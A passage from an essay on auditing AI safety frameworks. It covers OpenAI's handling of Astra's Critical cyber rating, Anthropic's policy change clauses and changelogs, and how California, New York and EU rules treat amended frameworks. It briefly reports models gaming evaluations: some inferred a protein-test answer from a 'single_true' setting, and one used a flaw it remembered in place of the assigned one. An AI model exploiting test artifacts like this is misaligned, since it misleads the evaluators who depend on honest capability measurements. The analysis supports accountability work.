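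OpenAI partly answered the question on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the unreleased model involved in the break-in had never received that designation. Neither announcement explains why the attack did not meet the second definition.

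Astra, which OpenAI said had no part in the attack, moved from a possible Critical rating to release in 27 days.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Announced plans to revise the framework, disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
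| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The pauses were partial. The two-week pause covered some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. According to OpenAI, this pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI said that some Astra training and evaluations already met its new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

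Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI was pausing some work but that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on when its duty to halt began, which an auditor would have to establish. OpenAI could argue that the duty began on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was Critical. But in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and the same approach would make Astra Critical from 7 August.

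The other is the date on which OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. If it had done so by 7 August, no halt was due, but if it finished later in August, the Astra training it did in between would be a breach on the precautionary reading. On 18 August, the company said it had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, which might count as specifying safeguards, and had started to implement them. An auditor should ask for the dated standard and for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on whether it was adequate.

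### The text that applied to Astra

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework 16 days before it released Astra. It said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described OpenAI as rewriting it now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. Less than three months earlier, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, it had said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

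OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and no newer version seems to have appeared before the release. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating, it linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2. The two definitions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also match those in version 2 almost word for word.

To OpenAI's credit, it applied the old threshold and gave Astra the more demanding rating. It had a rewrite under way and a valuable model waiting for release, and could have tried to adopt a higher threshold first.

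On 18 November, with the rewrite apparently still under way, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document describes safeguards from research through public release, which is much the same ground the new framework is supposed to cover. An auditor should find out whether OpenAI regards it as a set of commitments or only as a description of what the company currently does.

### Opportunism or better information

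One reason to suspect opportunism is that the company sees a model's results before anyone else. It can begin drafting an amendment as soon as the scores rise, while outsiders see only the published change. Another is that the company bears the burden of compliance, which gives it a strong reason to decide that an old rule was badly drafted. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and it said that stronger security had greatly delayed research.

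Critics can also question who is left to defend the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the team remains. While this is disputed, the report is weak evidence about why OpenAI is rewriting its framework.

The opposing argument is that nobody can define a dangerous capability precisely until a model is close to having it. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are an example. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from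 recently disclosed flaws. A much weaker model would have failed both tests, and OpenAI might never have noticed the problem.

Anthropic similarly says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its experience with autonomous replication supports this, since it set a threshold early and later decided it was too low.

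The two arguments are compatible. When a model nears a threshold, the company has both better information and a stronger motive to change it, so either argument would lead us to expect a late change.

The argument from better information also supports some rule changes better than others. A developer can learn from a new model that a test is too easy or that a definition covers harmless abilities. It learns much less about whether employees might steal model weights, so the argument offers little support for version 2.2. The argument also doesn't easily justify weakening the consequence of crossing a threshold. If OpenAI learned that its Critical definition covered models that were not very dangerous, it could correct the definition and keep the promise to halt.

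### Signs that help tell them apart

An auditor can seldom prove why a company changed a rule, but can find evidence of when the company changed it, whether the change loosened or tightened it, who asked for the change, and whether the company also applied the old rule and reported the result.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Who asked | Old rule or test also reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing interval, October 2024 | After a deadline missed by 3 days | Looser | Not stated, though Anthropic cites its testing teams' experience | Yes |
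| Anthropic's insider exclusion, May 2025 | 8 days before activation | Looser | Not stated | Not in the changelog |
| Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, April 2026 | 37 days after version 3.0 | Less demanding of two readings | Readers | Not in the changelog |
| OpenAI's biology tests for Critical, September 2026 | Work began before Astra's tests, according to OpenAI | Unclear | Not stated | Yes |
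| OpenAI's framework rewrite | Announced 11 days after the first Astra finding | Unknown until publication | Not stated | Yes, for Astra |

Publication dates are a crude measure of an amendment's timing, because a company may work on an amendment for months before publishing it. The auditor should compare the date of the first draft with the date of the first internal result suggesting that the old rule would soon bind. A draft that predates the result is good evidence against opportunism. For version 2.2, the relevant documents would be the drafts of the footnote, the early test results for Opus 4 and any internal assessment of whether Anthropic could meet the existing security standard.

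A series of changes is better evidence than one loosened rule, since some rules really are too strict. A company that learns from experience should sometimes find that a threshold was too high or a safeguard too weak, and tighten its rules even when this delays a release. OpenAI tightened its practice in August, when it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. But it can relax a practice without changing the framework, so the auditor should check whether the new text requires such measures.

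A request from a security engineer or an outside reviewer is more reassuring than one from a team with a launch date, but the person who raises a problem might not be the one who chooses the solution. Anthropic said that readers had prompted version 3.1 of its policy by pointing out unclear language in version 3.0. One passage could have meant that AI had doubled the rate of progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of progress. As it notes elsewhere in the policy, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, so the threshold it chose is harder to reach and would trigger its commitments later.

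Reporting the old test's result alongside the new one's is the most useful sign, because it removes much of what a company could gain from a well-timed change. If the two results agree, the change did not affect the outcome. If they disagree, readers can see how much depends on the new test and judge the reasons for the change themselves.

When OpenAI was replacing two of the three biology tests it had used to look for Critical capability, it reported Astra's results on those two tests a final time in the OpenAI system card. Astra scored 0% on the old protein-binding test, against a threshold of 30%. On the old DNA-design test, it beat a standard design method 11% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. It also fell short on all four tests in the new set, which includes the one OpenAI kept. Astra was therefore not Critical in biology under either the old or the new tests.

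OpenAI also gave specific reasons for dropping the two tests. In the protein test, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, and was not told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". An outsider can assess such a reason much more easily than a general statement that a test is outdated.

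The lower High threshold for biology shows why the old results need to stay public. Astra exceeded the indicative level on three of four tests, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because models may be reaching the top of the tests' range. On the two remaining tests, Astra would have exceeded the level on only one, so the evidence for a High rating would look weaker even though the model was the same. OpenAI would have good technical reasons for the retirements, but an auditor would still want to see the full set of results for at least one more release.

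OpenAI also retired two older cybersecurity tests because they had become too easy. Their removal matters less for Astra, because OpenAI had used those tests to identify High models and rated Astra at the higher Critical level based on other evidence.

When OpenAI publishes its new framework, an auditor can apply the new Critical definition to the results in Astra's system card. If Astra would still be Critical, the new wording has not raised the threshold above the first model to reach it. If Astra would be only High, OpenAI should explain which of the model's demonstrated abilities it no longer considers Critical, and why. The auditor should also check whether the new framework still includes the promise to halt development.

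## Company rules on notice, board approval and changelogs

When a company rewrites a threshold as a model approaches it, the company's own procedure for making changes may be the only constraint. A policy's change clause sets out who may propose a change, who must approve it and when the public learns of it. An auditor can test whether the company followed this clause, as with any other commitment in the policy. If the company skipped a step, the old policy may still apply, which can affect the rest of the audit.

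The auditor should judge each amendment by the change clause in the version it replaces. Otherwise a company could adopt a new version by any method, as long as the new version allowed that method.

### The clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a short clause that covers every change to the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union, has a longer clause that requires less of the company before a change takes effect.

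| Element | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers or executive leadership | Dated proposal and drafts |
| Who approves | Board | Not named | Dated resolution with the full text attached |
| Who else takes part | Long-Term Benefit Trust, consulted | Legal team runs the process; a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board see material updates "for oversight" | Minutes and consultation records |
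| Which changes count | All | Only material updates go to the boards and the changelog | Company's classification of each edit |
| When the public learns | On or before the effective date | Within 30 days of the update | Server logs and independent web archives |
| What record the company keeps | Differences from the previous text | Changes and reasons, for material updates | Auditor's own comparison of the texts |

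To confirm that Anthropic's board approved a policy change, an auditor needs a board resolution dated on or before the effective date, with the approved text attached. The auditor should compare that text with the published version. Minutes showing that directors discussed "updates to the policy" would not be enough, since the directors might have seen only a summary or an earlier draft.

The "Update and approval process" section of OpenAI's framework does not name anyone who approves an update. The legal team decides which updates are needed. The two boards receive material updates, but the clause does not require them to see an update before it takes effect or to agree to it. An auditor can therefore check that someone presented a material update to the boards, but cannot report a missing approval as a breach. It would still be worth finding out who authorised the update and reporting that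 the framework does not specify this.

Consultation is harder to test than approval because a company can claim to have consulted someone after a single phone call. Consultation does not require the trustees to agree, so a reasonable test is whether they saw the actual text and had time to respond, and whether the directors received their views before voting.

The Trust has more power over some individual decisions than over the policy itself. Any Risk Report that relies heavily on the comparison with competitors needs the Trust's approval, but the board could remove that requirement after only consulting the Trust. The Trust has indirect influence because it elects some directors. Still, an auditor should pay particular attention to any amendment that reduces the Trust's role.

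Read literally, Anthropic's rules required board approval even for the typo corrections in version 3.4, because they have no materiality test. This is somewhat excessive, but it stops staff from avoiding the board by calling an edit trivial. If OpenAI classes an update as immaterial, it does not have to present the update to a board, record it in a changelog or publish it within 30 days, and its framework does not define "material". An auditor should therefore list every difference between the old and new texts, including those the company considered immaterial, and check whether any of them would change the outcome of a case.

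OpenAI also warns that parts of the framework are provisional. It calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory" and expects that they may change substantially. This warning should not lead an auditor to class a later change as immaterial. If a new tier would let OpenAI release a model that it would have held back under the old one, the change is material even though readers knew the tiers might change.

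OpenAI's 30-day allowance for publishing changes means the public may be reading an outdated framework. Suppose OpenAI drops a safeguard on 1 June, releases a model without it on 10 June and publishes the change on 1 July. It has met its deadline, but anyone who checked the framework on release day would have thought the safeguard was still required. Because OpenAI discloses the possible delay, an auditor should apply the new text from 1 June, but report that the release would have broken the text that was public at the time. Anthropic has no such allowance, so a weaker text that it has not yet published should not excuse its conduct.

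Neither company gives the public time to object before a change takes effect. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it starts to apply, so outsiders may learn of a change only once it is in force.

OpenAI's clause also covers only the Frontier Governance Framework. The promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the separate Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to senior leadership. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 therefore falls under that process. But OpenAI has promised to keep the Frontier Governance Framework up to date with its other policies, so an auditor should check whether the rewrite leads to matching changes there.

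Other developers have committed to less detailed procedures. In September 2025, Google DeepMind committed to updating its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it had reason to think the framework was no longer adequate. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it expected to revise the document as the technology and its understanding of the risks developed, which gives an auditor very little to test. xAI planned in its February 2025 draft to publish a revised version within three months, but took about six. An auditor can confirm a missed date like that from public records alone. To test approval at any of these companies, the auditor would first have to ask who has the authority to change the framework, and whether an internal document records this.

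### How Anthropic's clause has changed

Anthropic has kept board approval since 2023 but has loosened the wording around it.

| Element | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same |
| Role of the Trust | Board approves "following consultation" | Board approves "in consultation with" the Trust | Same |
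| Publication | Before Anthropic implements the change | Before the change takes effect | On or before the effective date |
| Record | Updates noted in the document | Differences recorded in a changelog | Same |

Anthropic's first version required the board to consult the Trust before approving a change. "In consultation with" probably means the same thing, but a company could argue that it allows consultation and approval to happen at the same time. An auditor should still expect the consultation to come first, because trustees can hardly advise on a decision the board has already made.

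The first version of Anthropic's policy also used the change clause to restrict training. If a model triggered one of the tests for stronger protections before those protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test was too cautious, it had to write new tests and take the revised policy through the full update process, including board approval, before resuming training.

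Anthropic promised in the 2.x versions to update the public text "before any changes take effect". It announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day that version took effect. If version 3.0 applied from the start of that day, Anthropic published it a few hours late. Version 3.0 relaxed the rule to allow same-day publication, but the relaxed rule did not cover version 3.0's own release, because version 2.2 was still in force until the change took effect.

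A delay of a few hours probably harmed nobody, and Anthropic may have posted the document before it treated the new rules as binding. An auditor who knew the times of publication and adoption could determine whether Anthropic broke the rule, and would report a minor exception at most. The change to the rule matters more than the possible breach, and Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 does not mention that change.

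### Checking a changelog against the texts

A company writes its own changelog and chooses which changes to include. The auditor should obtain the full text of the old and new commitments, compare them with software, and match each difference to a changelog entry. Any difference without an entry needs an explanation. The auditor can check the results against the company's redline but should not use it in place of this comparison, because the company prepared the redline too.

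Anthropic promised in its policy to record the differences from the previous text, but the changelog entry for version 3.0 only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. An auditor should therefore find that Anthropic recorded the rewrite but not the differences. A line-by-line record would have been hard to read, but a list of the duties that Anthropic removed, changed or kept would have been feasible and would have served the purpose of the promise much better.

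Small revisions need the same comparison. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required a Risk Report to cover an internal model, used only by staff, if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. In version 3.4, the risks must go beyond those of models covered by a previous Risk Report, which may include internal models.

Suppose a February report covered an internal model that was riskier than anything Anthropic had released. By July, that model is still unreleased, and staff are using a second internal model that is just as risky. Version 3.0 would require the next report to cover the second model. Version 3.4 would not, unless Anthropic was using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. None of the changelog entries from 3.1 to 3.4 describes this change. The closest entry, for version 3.3, mentions a refined approach to "off-cycle updates",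 the analyses of individual models that Anthropic publishes between Risk Reports.

There may be a good reason for the new comparison. If Anthropic has already publicly analysed a given level of risk, a second analysis may add little. But someone who relied on the changelog would not know to ask about the change.

Anthropic also describes some changes differently on its policy page and in the policy's changelog. On the page, it lists two updates in version 3.1 and says that neither significantly changes the substance. In the changelog, it lists a third, on how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. An auditor should collect both accounts, because differences between them can show which changes to examine.

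Readers can easily miss a change that appears in only one of these places. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the ASL-4 tests in advance. Obsolete later had to clarify that a redline linked from the policy page discussed the change, although the page itself did not highlight it. The journalist had overlooked the redline while investigating that promise.

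Anthropic told the newsletter Obsolete that its current policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was getting close. Version 1.0 of the policy supports Obsolete's account, since it required both a definition and the test protocols. A changelog entry that covered only the thresholds would have left out the commitment on tests.

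When the newsletter asked what a commitment meant if the company could retract it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy at any time and pointed to its "defined process". That is a fair response to a claim that Anthropic has no procedure, but it doesn't address the complaint about scrutiny, because a company can follow every step of this process and still leave outsiders unaware of what it removed.

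The policy page now lists redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but none for 2.1. The clarification may therefore refer to the redline for 2.2, which would have repeated the earlier changelog entry, or to a link that Anthropic has since removed. A May 2025 copy of the page from an independent web archive could show which. An auditor should also look for archived copies of the linked files, because a company can replace a document without changing the page that links to it.

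Even old changelog entries can change. In version 2.1, Anthropic's entry on the 2024 update referred to having "our Board of Directors" approve tests in advance. By version 3.0, the wording in that entry was "our Board". The edit is harmless, but it shows that the history in the latest document may differ from what Anthropic first published.

Archived copies may also be too far apart to show whether a company met a deadline. If the deadline was 8 July, and a copy from 6 July shows the old policy while the next, from 9 July, shows the new one, the company could have published the change on time or late. The auditor would need the company's server logs to date the change more precisely, and could use the archived copies to check that the logs were plausible.

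### When the company breaks its change clause

Suppose a policy requires staff to run a security check every Monday and the board to approve all amendments. On 1 April 2026, the company publishes a new version without the check, and staff stop running it. The board does not approve the new version until 22 April, so staff have missed the checks due on 6, 13 and 20 April.

On one view, the new version did not take effect until the board approved it, so the company missed three required checks. On the other, the new version took effect on 1 April, so the company missed no checks but broke its change clause. The first view leads to security findings, and the second to a governance finding that a reader might dismiss as paperwork.

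The case for treating the amendment as ineffective is that a policy binds the company until the company changes it through its own procedure. A manager does not gain the board's authority by publishing a new text on a website. If auditors accepted the new text anyway, a company could get all the benefits of a weaker rule and receive only one procedural finding, which would make board approval optional in practice.

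There are good arguments for letting a defective amendment stand. Staff and the public read the new version and had no reason to doubt it. If every defect cancelled an amendment, an incomplete changelog entry could revive a policy that everyone thought the company had replaced months earlier. The auditor would be enforcing a text that nobody was using, and might not discover the defect until the end of the year. The result could also be extreme. If publication a few hours late had cancelled version 3.0, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, version 2.2 might still have been in force weeks later, including its duty to pause training.

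A company could also exploit the rule. If it tightened a requirement without proper approval and then failed to meet it, it could cite its own mistake to claim that the stricter version never applied. An auditor should not accept this. A company that publishes a stricter requirement as its current policy should have to follow it until it publicly corrects the mistake.

For weaker rules, the better approach is to ask what the missing step was for.

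| Missing step | When the weaker rule takes effect for the audit |
|---|---|
| Board approval | When the board approves it |
| Publication required before the change | When the company publishes it |
| Consultation | On the stated effective date |
| Complete changelog entry | On the stated effective date |

A change needs board approval before it can take effect, because only the board has the authority to make it. Approval on 22 April therefore does not excuse the three checks missed earlier, even if the resolution backdates the change to 1 April. Publication also matters, because outsiders are entitled to rely on the text they can see. A poor changelog makes a change harder to find, but treating the change as ineffective for that reason would be excessive, since anyone can still read the new policy in full.

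The hardest case to decide is an amendment that the board approved without the required consultation with the Trust. On balance, the amendment should stand, because the board could have rejected the Trust's advice. Auditors should still report the missing consultation as a serious breach in its own right, because the Trust is the only body outside the board with a formal role in changing Anthropic's policy, and a requirement with no consequences is easy to skip. The case for treating the board's approval as invalid would be much stronger if executives had falsely told the directors that the trustees had been consulted.

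In all four situations, the auditor should report the breach of the change clause separately from any breach of the underlying rule. If the company later properly adopts a complete new version, that version takes effect whatever was wrong with the previous one. This is another reason to check what the board saw. Approving the full text adopts everything in it, but directors who saw only a redline may never have considered an unapproved change already in the previous version.

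OpenAI's clause leaves less room to dispute whether a change took effect. It names no approver, and it allows OpenAI to publish an update after making it, which implies that the update is already in effect before publication. If OpenAI published a material change after 45 days instead of 30, the auditor would report that it was 15 days late but would have little basis for treating the change as void.

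Anthropic replaced its autonomy tests under version 1.0 of its policy, and the replacement may have required a policy update. If it did, and an improper change has no effect, the old tests were still mandatory and Anthropic failed to run them. If the change took effect anyway, Anthropic ran the right tests but skipped a procedure. Anthropic listed the episode as a shortfall without saying which of these had happened. If the new tests were better, as Anthropic argued, the safety risk was probably small, but the policy could still have required the old tests.

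### Relaxing a requirement without amending the policy

Some policies let a company lower its safeguards without changing the text. The version number and changelog then stay the same, so an auditor who looks only for amendments will miss the weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements for a type of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

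An auditor should treat these conditions as part of the audit criteria. The lower safeguards complied with the framework only if OpenAI met the conditions; otherwise, the original safeguards were still required. The evidence would include the assessment of the rival's model, the comparison of safeguards and the public acknowledgement. The first two should date from before the adjustment. The conditions are demanding, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and it may know little about a competitor's undisclosed protections.

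The escape clause in the 2.x versions of Anthropic's policy was less precise. In a footnote to the change clause, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because of a competitor. Since the footnote was attached to the change clause, it most naturally reads as describing a possible amendment, which would have needed board approval and prior publication. But Anthropic did not say so, and someone could have read the footnote as permission to lower the safeguards immediately. An auditor should have required the full procedure, since nothing in the footnote exempted the company from it.

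In version 3.4, some duties depend on competitors from the start. For example, Anthropic must delay "highly capable" models when it is clearly ahead. That duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it has not shown that it has contained the risk.

Anthropic must have "clear evidence" about competitors before this duty requires a delay, but a change in its own belief is enough to end the delay. Suppose Anthropic delays a model on 1 March, a competitor announces impressive test results on 20 March, and Anthropic releases its model the next day. The company may have complied without an amendment or a board vote. An auditor would need Anthropic's assessment of the lead from 20 March, and should check whether the company examined the competitor's results or just accepted the announcement. An assessment that Anthropic wrote after the release would be much weaker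 evidence.

Anthropic also commits to making "a significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, but it need not delay a release. This is the only one of the three competitor commitments that does not depend on a highly capable model. An auditor could test it now by asking which competitors' safeguards Anthropic reviewed during the year and what it did about the better ones.

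Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. This makes judgement calls likely and is a reason to record them. The policy does not require Anthropic to announce when it starts or stops treating a competitor commitment as active. Risk Reports may reveal some of this, but Williams and Freund note that these reports still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

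Meta's thresholds also depended on what other companies released. The test in its 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If another company releases a model that is just as useful to the attacker, Meta's model may no longer meet that test, even though neither the model nor the framework has changed. An auditor would have to establish which other models were available on the date of Meta's decision.

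Anthropic's policy says the company will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This is the policy's only such warning, and it covers only the Roadmap's non-binding goals. The clause on changing the policy itself has no equivalent, so the board could relax a binding rule because the company cannot meet it and still follow the procedure.

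## What the law says about changing a published safety framework

Six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement is voluntary, as are many of the promises these auditors might check. Other promises have legal force, so a company can break the law by changing them even if it follows its own procedure for doing so.

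California and New York allow a company to weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons for the change. The European Union's code of practice sets minimum requirements that a signatory's framework must continue to meet. Under all three, a later change probably does not excuse an earlier breach.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
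| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons | Only if the framework stays state of the art and risks stay acceptable |
| Notice of a change | To the public within 30 days, if material | To the public within 30 days, if material | To the EU's AI Office within five business days |
| When the new text binds | Not specified, probably on adoption | Not specified, probably on adoption | When the company confirms it |
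| Earlier breaches | Probably still punishable | Probably still punishable, from 2027 | The company must record them |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Code, but fines under the AI Act |

### California's duty to comply

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and how the company updates the framework.

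California law requires a company to follow its published safety framework, which makes the company's own promises legally binding. But the law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards they should trigger. A company can replace a strict rule with a lax one and is then legally bound only by the lax one.

A company that makes a "material modification" has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term. An auditor could again ask whether the edit would change the outcome of a realistic case, though a company might reply that an edit affecting only rare cases is too minor to be material.

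SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. A company could meet the requirement by writing that the old rule cost too much. However, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and the company's compliance with its framework. If a company attributes a change to new research when its internal papers show that it wanted to meet a launch date, the justification may be illegal. An auditor can check for this by comparing the published reasons with drafts and emails from the time of the change.

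The same ban makes retroactive redefinition riskier. A company that breaks a rule in June and uses a July definition to report that it complied may have committed two violations, breaking the rule and misdescribing its compliance. It would have a defence to the second if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The law does not specify whether nine days without a required safeguard would count as one violation or nine.

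When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and the other steps it took to comply with the framework. This gives the auditor a dated account of what the company thought the framework required. If the company redacts a document it publishes under the law, it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the full text of a withdrawn framework should still exist.

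### When a new text starts to bind

SB 53 has no rule about when a modified framework takes effect. The most natural reading is that the new framework binds the company as soon as the company adopts it, because the company has 30 days to publish a modification it has already made. On another reading, the company must comply with the framework on its website, so the old text binds it until the new one appears there. The second reading fits the law's aim of transparency better, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes. No court appears to have decided the question.

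Suppose a company's framework requires it to monitor all internal use of its most capable model. On 1 March, staff begin using the model without monitoring. The company drops the requirement on 10 March and publishes the new framework, along with its reasons for the change, on 5 April.

| Period | Adopted text | Public text | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 March | Monitoring required | Monitoring required | Breach |
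| 10 March to 4 April | No monitoring required | Monitoring required | Breach only if a new text must be public before it binds |
| From 5 April | No monitoring required | No monitoring required | No breach |

The company met its 9 April deadline for publishing the change. An auditor can report the result under both texts without settling the legal question about the middle period.

The breach in early March should remain punishable even though the company has since changed its framework, because the law that imposes the penalty has not changed. SB 53 penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and by 9 March the company had failed to comply. It could argue that this phrase refers to its current framework, but then any company could escape a penalty by amending its framework before the state sued.

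### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a company cannot breach it in 2026, and an audit of 2027 will start with whichever framework the company has in place on that date.

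The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) largely copies California's duties. A large developer must comply with its own framework, review it yearly and publish material changes with a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The same arguments arise as in California about when a framework's new text becomes binding and whether earlier breaches remain punishable.

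New York's law differs in the size of its penalties. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million, so a company that has broken a rule in its framework once has more to gain from repealing that rule, because the same conduct would then carry no penalty.

The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it adopt rules to implement the law. In those rules, the office could define "material modification" or specify when a change takes effect. It may also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which would give auditors a copy that the companies could not later replace. SB 53 does not grant such broad rulemaking power.

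### The floor in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the accompanying code of practice is not. A developer can sign the Code or show in another way that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

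*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks, meaning its large-scale risks to the public, are acceptable. It could still replace a clumsy safeguard with a better one, or raise a threshold that it can show was too low. But unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies, the Code makes no exception for a company whose competitors have weaker safeguards. The requirements are somewhat weakened because the company makes the initial judgement about what is acceptable, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, can question that judgement.

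The Code sometimes requires a company to change its criteria just as a model reaches a threshold. For most kinds of risk, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and it defines the highest in almost the same words as the Critical level that Astra met. If OpenAI offers Astra in the EU, OpenAI seems to need a fourth tier. The published framework only summarizes the one OpenAI uses for the Code, so an auditor should check whether the full version has a fourth tier.

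Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If a company estimates March and raises the threshold for the next tier in February, the auditor has dated evidence that the company expected to cross the original threshold.

For every update, including minor ones, a signatory must record what changed and why, with a version number and a date. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of "confirming" the update. The Code leaves each signatory to describe how it confirms an update, so the signatory's procedure determines when the new text binds.

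Samwald and colleagues also require a framework assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think that its framework or its adherence to it has become inadequate. The assessment must list and explain every instance of non-adherence since the last one. So if a company breaks a rule in March and repeals it in April, the March breach still belongs on the list. A company may also need to do an early assessment after a serious incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably qualifies, and an auditor of OpenAI should ask for the assessment that followed.

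A company's framework can be looser than the Code it is supposed to implement. The Code requires a company to give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities have not changed. OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether an update is needed, and considers it unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. An auditor who checked OpenAI only against its own framework could miss a departure from the Code.

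These reports also matter for audits of model behaviour. A signatory must include the system prompt and a specification of how it intends the model to operate, and it normally has to give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office should therefore have a copy of the specification that applied at release, even if the company later rewrites the public version.

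The Code has no fines, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company's failure to follow its own framework would be evidence of a breach but, unlike in California, would not be enough on its own. Changing the framework later would not alter what the Act required at the time.

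### Legal documents and voluntary policies

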